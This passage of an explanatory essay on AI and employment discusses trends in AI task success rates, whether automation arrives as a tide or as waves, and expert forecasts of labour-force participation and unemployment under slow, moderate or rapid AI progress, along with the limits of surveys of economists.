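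The best models' success rate on tasks of about an hour and a half rose from 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. Their failure rate halves every 2.2 to 2.8 years. If it starts at 30% and halves every two and a half years, it will reach about 7% by the end of 2030. That means 93% success, which fits the researchers' projection of 88 to 97%. They regard their projection as an upper bound because progress could slow.

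These percentages apply only to text-heavy tasks that AI already seemed able to help with, so they do not mean that AI can do 60% of all work.

A tide is less of a shock to workers than a wave and gives them more warning, but it leaves fewer unaffected jobs to move to. Leicht's worry about AI overtaking people while they retrain is therefore more serious with a tide.

The warning could still be short if employers wait for AI to reach a certain standard. Suppose they hand over a task once AI succeeds 90% of the time, and that failure rates halve every two and a half years. With the slope that Mertens and colleagues found, AI succeeds at 87% of ten-hour tasks when it reaches 90% on one-hour tasks, so the longer tasks reach the standard only about ten months later. If the slope were much steeper, and AI succeeded at only 50% of ten-hour tasks at that point, they would take almost six years.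 A tide that raises AI's abilities on short and long tasks together could therefore cause more sudden job losses than waves that reach short tasks years before long ones. The losses would still be spread out somewhat, because success ranged from 50% in legal work to 69% in installation, maintenance and repair, and some firms would adopt AI later than others.

Neither pattern shows whether automation will be one-off or sustained. If AI mastered text-based tasks and then stopped improving at anything else, job losses would be very large but one-off. The Remote Labor Index covers work that language models were bad at until recently, so the rise from 6 projects to 38 suggests that AI's progress extends beyond text.

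### What forecasters expect for jobs

Between October 2025 and February 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute and its partners surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI specialists from companies and policy organisations, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked them for their overall expectations, and then for what they would expect if AI reached one of three levels by 2030:

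- **Slow progress:** AI is a capable assistant that can do half of the freelance software jobs that take a person a day.
- **Moderate progress:** AI can do almost all freelance software jobs that take five days, and robo-taxis can drive anywhere people can.
- **Rapid progress:** AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, including everything done by freelance programmers, paralegals and clerical workers.

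In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, economists on average gave slow AI progress a 39% chance, moderate progress 47% and rapid progress 14%. The AI specialists gave moderate and rapid progress a combined 62%, almost the same as the economists' 61%. An ability counted only if AI was as cheap and reliable at it as a person.

The main employment question was about the participation rate, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. The rate was 62.6% in January 2025. The table gives the economists' median forecasts.

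| | Participation, 2030 | Participation, 2050 | Unemployment, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AI progress is slow | 61.5% | 59.2% | 5% |
| Overall expectation | 61.0% | 58.3% | 5% |
| If AI progress is rapid | 59.3% | 55.0% | 6% |

Even with rapid progress, the economists expected unemployment far below the 10 to 20% in Amodei's forecast. They expected AI to affect labor force participation more than unemployment, so much of the harm would not show up in the unemployment rate. Together, the two columns for 2030 imply that about 58.4% of adults would have jobs if progress were slow and 55.7% if it were rapid. With 270 million adults, the difference is about 7 million jobs.

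Karger and colleagues estimate that rapid AI progress would eliminate about 10 million jobs by 2050. They multiply the 4.2-point gap in labour force participation between slow and rapid progress by the adult population, which gives 11 million, and round down. The calculation assumes that slow progress eliminates no jobs. The rest of the fall in participation has other causes, mainly an ageing population.

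The groups' forecasts differed less than their reputations suggest. All of them expected faster progress to lower participation. Superforecasters' medians for 2050 were 58.2% overall and 54.6% with rapid progress, very close to the economists'. The public's overall forecast was higher, at 60%. AI specialists differed mainly on growth. With rapid progress, they expected the economy to grow by 5.3% a year in the late 2040s, while economists expected 3.5%. They also expected business and analytical jobs to shrink to 18% of the labour force by 2050, while economists expected them to stay at 20 or 21%.

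Economists' most common reason for expecting modest growth was that firms would adopt AI slowly and unevenly. This is a reasonable objection to a forecast for 2030, but it is less convincing for 2050, when firms would have had twenty years to adopt machines that are better than people at most things and no more expensive.

### Whether experts disagree about AI or about economics

Economists still disagreed when told to assume rapid AI progress, which counts against Cunningham's argument that forecasters disagree mainly about how capable AI will become. Karger and colleagues combined the economists' forecasts, including each economist's uncertainty, into a single range, with a 10% chance of a result below it and a 10% chance of one above it. For labor force participation in 2030, the range was 57 to 65%, and it widened to 53 to 64% when the economists assumed rapid progress. For 2050, again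 with rapid progress, it ran from below 45% to almost 65%.

These ranges reflect both disagreement between economists and each economist's own uncertainty. Karger and colleagues therefore also used statistical methods to separate the sources of disagreement, and found that most of it about the long run was over how highly capable AI would affect the economy.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Two economists agree that participation in 2050 would be 4.2 points lower with rapid progress than with slow progress. One gives rapid progress a 10% chance; the other gives it 30%, and gives slow progress a chance 20 points lower than the first does. Their overall forecasts differ by only 0.8 points. Two other economists both give rapid progress a 14% chance, but one thinks it would leave participation at 61% and the other at 45.5%. If they agree about everything else, their forecasts differ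 by 2.2 points.

The result for 2050 has a weakness, because the three descriptions specify AI's abilities only for 2030. One economist may assume that progress then stops and another that it continues for twenty years, and the method would count their disagreement about AI as one about economics. The forecasts for 2030 avoid most of this problem, and their range also widened under rapid progress. Better benchmark scores alone are therefore unlikely to end the dispute about jobs.

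### What surveys of economists can establish

Smaller surveys also show no consensus. In June 2026 The Wall Street Journal surveyed 16 economists. Eight expected AI to cause no net change in jobs, five expected a loss and two a gain. The University of Chicago's Clark Center has asked a panel of leading economists whether AI will substantially raise growth or unemployment over the next decade. Karger and colleagues report that most agreed AI would raise productivity but were unsure by how much.

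Such surveys are good evidence that economists do not generally expect mass unemployment soon, but weaker evidence that it will not happen. An economist who expects no net change in jobs may still expect millions of people to lose theirs and millions of others to find new ones. With only 16 respondents, two people changing their answers could have raised the number of pessimists from five to seven.

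The larger study also has a selection problem. Only 147 of the 4,866 experts invited, or 3%, completed the survey. The economists who took part were younger and more often European than those invited, and only two came from the group of well-known economists, such as Nobel laureates. Adjusting for experience and region changed the results little, but could not correct for any difference in outlook between people willing to spend eight hours on a survey about AI and everyone else invited. The survey also closed before Fable 5 raised the best score on the Remote Labor Index to 15.8%.

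Small changes in wording can matter more than any of this. In a survey led by Grace of 2,778 AI researchers, the median forecast was 2047 for AI outperforming people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires employers to use AI. The previous survey's median for full automation was 2164, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026).
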